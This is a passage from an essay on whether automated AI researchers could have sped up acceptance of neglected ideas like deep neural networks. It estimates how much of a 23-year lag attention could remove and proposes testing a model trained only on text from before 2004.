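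AI tools may also be narrowing what human scientists study. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Hao and colleagues, who analyzed more than 41 million papers and found that AI tools made individual scientists more productive but reduced the range of topics studied across science. The tools may not be the only cause, because scientists are most likely to use them on subjects that already have plenty of data.

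### How much of the 23 years could attention remove?

If unlimited attention had shortened the 23-year lag by a fraction f, the remaining lag would have been 23 × (1 − f) years.

| f | Lag left (years) | Year of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.7 | 2009 |
| 0.2 | 18.4 | 2007 |
| 0.3 | 16.1 | 2005 |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 2000 |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 1993 |

Unlimited attention means that someone immediately tries every affordable experiment and understands the result. It doesn't make chips faster or put more photographs on the web. Even if f is 0.5, unlimited attention would only have halved the wait.

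A limited increase in attention would bring most of this benefit. If attention is k times as plentiful and the fraction f of the lag that depends on it shrinks in proportion, the lag is 23 × (1 − f + f/k) years. With f = 0.5, ten times as much attention leaves a lag of 12.7 years, about a year longer than unlimited attention would. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the first few extra laboratories, and adding a millionth copy of an AI system would shorten the lag very little.

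By the earlier estimates, f was about 0.3 for a company, which would have had to wait until about 2005 for photographs, and roughly 0.2 for a university group, which would have had to wait until about 2007 for affordable computing. Each year of error in these dates changes f by about 0.04. To raise f to 0.5, the extra researchers would have had to find and label a million photographs by 2000. An AI system could do that labelling today, but building one that could do it in 2000 would already have required something like deep learning.

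For other neglected ideas, more attention may have been able to remove a much larger share of the delay. Desktop computers could have shown the value of rectified units five years earlier than they did, and more attention could have removed nearly all of that delay. Automated researchers should therefore be best at rescuing small techniques that ordinary computers can test. They would do less for an idea that still lacks the hardware or data it needs.

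### Ideas that fail small tests

Gwern argued that slow computers make general methods look bad. Having automated researchers pay more attention to those methods doesn't change that by itself. If a method overtakes its rivals only with a thousand times more computing power than a small test uses, a million agents running small tests will all correctly report that it does worse.

Agents could, however, run each test at two sizes and extrapolate. In the invented example used earlier to explain Gwern's argument, one can predict from the first two rows of the table that the general method will take the lead at about 500 times the original computation. This forecast requires only 11 units of computation for each method, and an agent could make one for every method in the literature.

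But a small measurement error could change this forecast a lot. If the second test had given the general method an error rate of 40% instead of 36%, the predicted crossing would move from 500 times the computation to about 4,600 times. With 600 test images, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty. An agent could reduce this uncertainty by using more test images and repeating the training, which people often didn't do when each run took days.

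Repeating the tests doesn't help if the method is missing a necessary part. Glorot and Bengio's deep networks with the old S-shaped units did little better than guessing on images of artificial shapes, so a graph of their results would have shown no promise at any size. Suppose a method needs three particular changes out of twenty plausible ones, and shows nothing until it has all three. Testing all 1,140 combinations would take 24 days on one chip, at half an hour each. If the effect only appears in a network the size of AlexNet, the same search would take 17 years on the computer that trained AlexNet. Agents can write all 1,140 programs in an afternoon, but running them would still require that much computing time.

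The agents in Chen and colleagues' project rarely used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, because every method had to finish in about half an hour on one chip. Later readers of the results will find few successes for reinforcement learning and might conclude that it suits these problems badly. Hooker's hardware lottery describes the same problem, except that the cause is a badly suited chip instead of a time limit.

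It is hard to predict which ideas deserve large experiments. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas that experts or a language model had written. Reviewers in an earlier study had rated the model's ideas as more novel, but after the researchers carried the ideas out, the scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which experiments will succeed and giving the most promising ones the most computing power. But a model trained on the experiments done by 2003 would have learned that deep networks usually do no better than shallow ones.

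A company with a thousand proposals and money for only ten large runs therefore has good reason to choose safe proposals. Suppose a run costs $1 million. A familiar improvement has a 50% chance of being worth $4 million, so it is worth $2 million on average. A neglected idea with a 2% chance of being worth $100 million is worth the same on average, but nobody can tell from the proposal whether the chance is 2% or 0.2%, and at 0.2% the run loses $800,000 on average.

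Diaz-Rodriguez suggests that someone proposing an idea should say what behaviour it predicts and test for that, which takes less computing than trying for a record score. In 1995, for example, someone could have measured how corrections shrink from layer to layer in a deep network, enlarged the starting weights, and checked whether the shrinking stopped. A small computer could have shown this even if the network's error rate hardly changed. A positive result would have removed one reason for thinking deep networks couldn't work, though it would not have proved that they were worth a million dollars.

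### An AI researcher that knows nothing after 2003

Researchers could test whether automated AI researchers would rescue neglected ideas or amplify the neglect by training a language model only on text published up to the end of 2003. That text would cover LeNet-5, the check reader, Simard's recipe for convolutional networks, and the referees' dislike of "neural networks" in titles. The testers would give the model a computing budget and ask it to find the best way to recognise objects in photographs. They could then see how much of the budget it used on neural networks and whether it found rectified units, better starting weights or dropout.

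The model's choices could be roughly compared with those of human researchers. At NIPS in 2004, titles that mentioned kernels or support vectors outnumbered those that mentioned neural networks by almost six to one. If the model divided its effort in about the same way, it would have inherited the researchers' preferences. But putting more effort into neural networks would not be enough to show good judgement, because a model that gave equal effort to every unpopular method would do that too. The testers would also have to measure how much effort it put into the unpopular methods of 2003 that never worked.

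Varying the conditions would make the test more informative. If the model chose neural networks more often when the papers omitted the names of authors and conferences, that would show that reputation had been influencing it. If it succeeded with the computing power of 2012 but failed with that of 2003, that would support the view that hardware held the field back. If a few thousand copies of the model succeeded with the computers of 2003, that would support the view that the field lacked researchers.

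A current model can't take this test by pretending that it is 2003, because its training data mentions AlexNet many times. Tang and Yang let their AI systems look up only papers that existed when the starting papers came out, but the models could have learned about later work in training. *IdeaTaste* better avoids this problem, because two of its six models, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, finished training before 2026. These two matched more of the 2026 ideas than the later models did, so exposure to the answers doesn't seem to have helped the others much.

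But *IdeaTaste* rewards agreement with what people did in the following year. A model that proposed AlexNet in 2003 would have scored badly, while one that proposed another kernel method would have scored well. The benchmark's library also starts with famous papers, then adds papers that cite them and any paper cited by at least two of those. This tends to leave out forgotten papers, which a model would most need to read to rescue neglected ideas.

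A model limited to text from before 2004 would also have much less training data, so it might fail because it was too weak to do research at all. The testers could check this by asking it to reproduce known results of the time, such as a plain SVM's error rate on handwritten digits. They would also have to exclude old web pages with later edits, since a single sentence about deep learning could reveal the answer.

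Running the test on today's literature would avoid both problems, because no one has written the answers yet. But after the end of 2003, most vision researchers took another nine years to accept neural networks. If the neglected ideas of 2026 take as long, nobody will be able to score the test before 2035.
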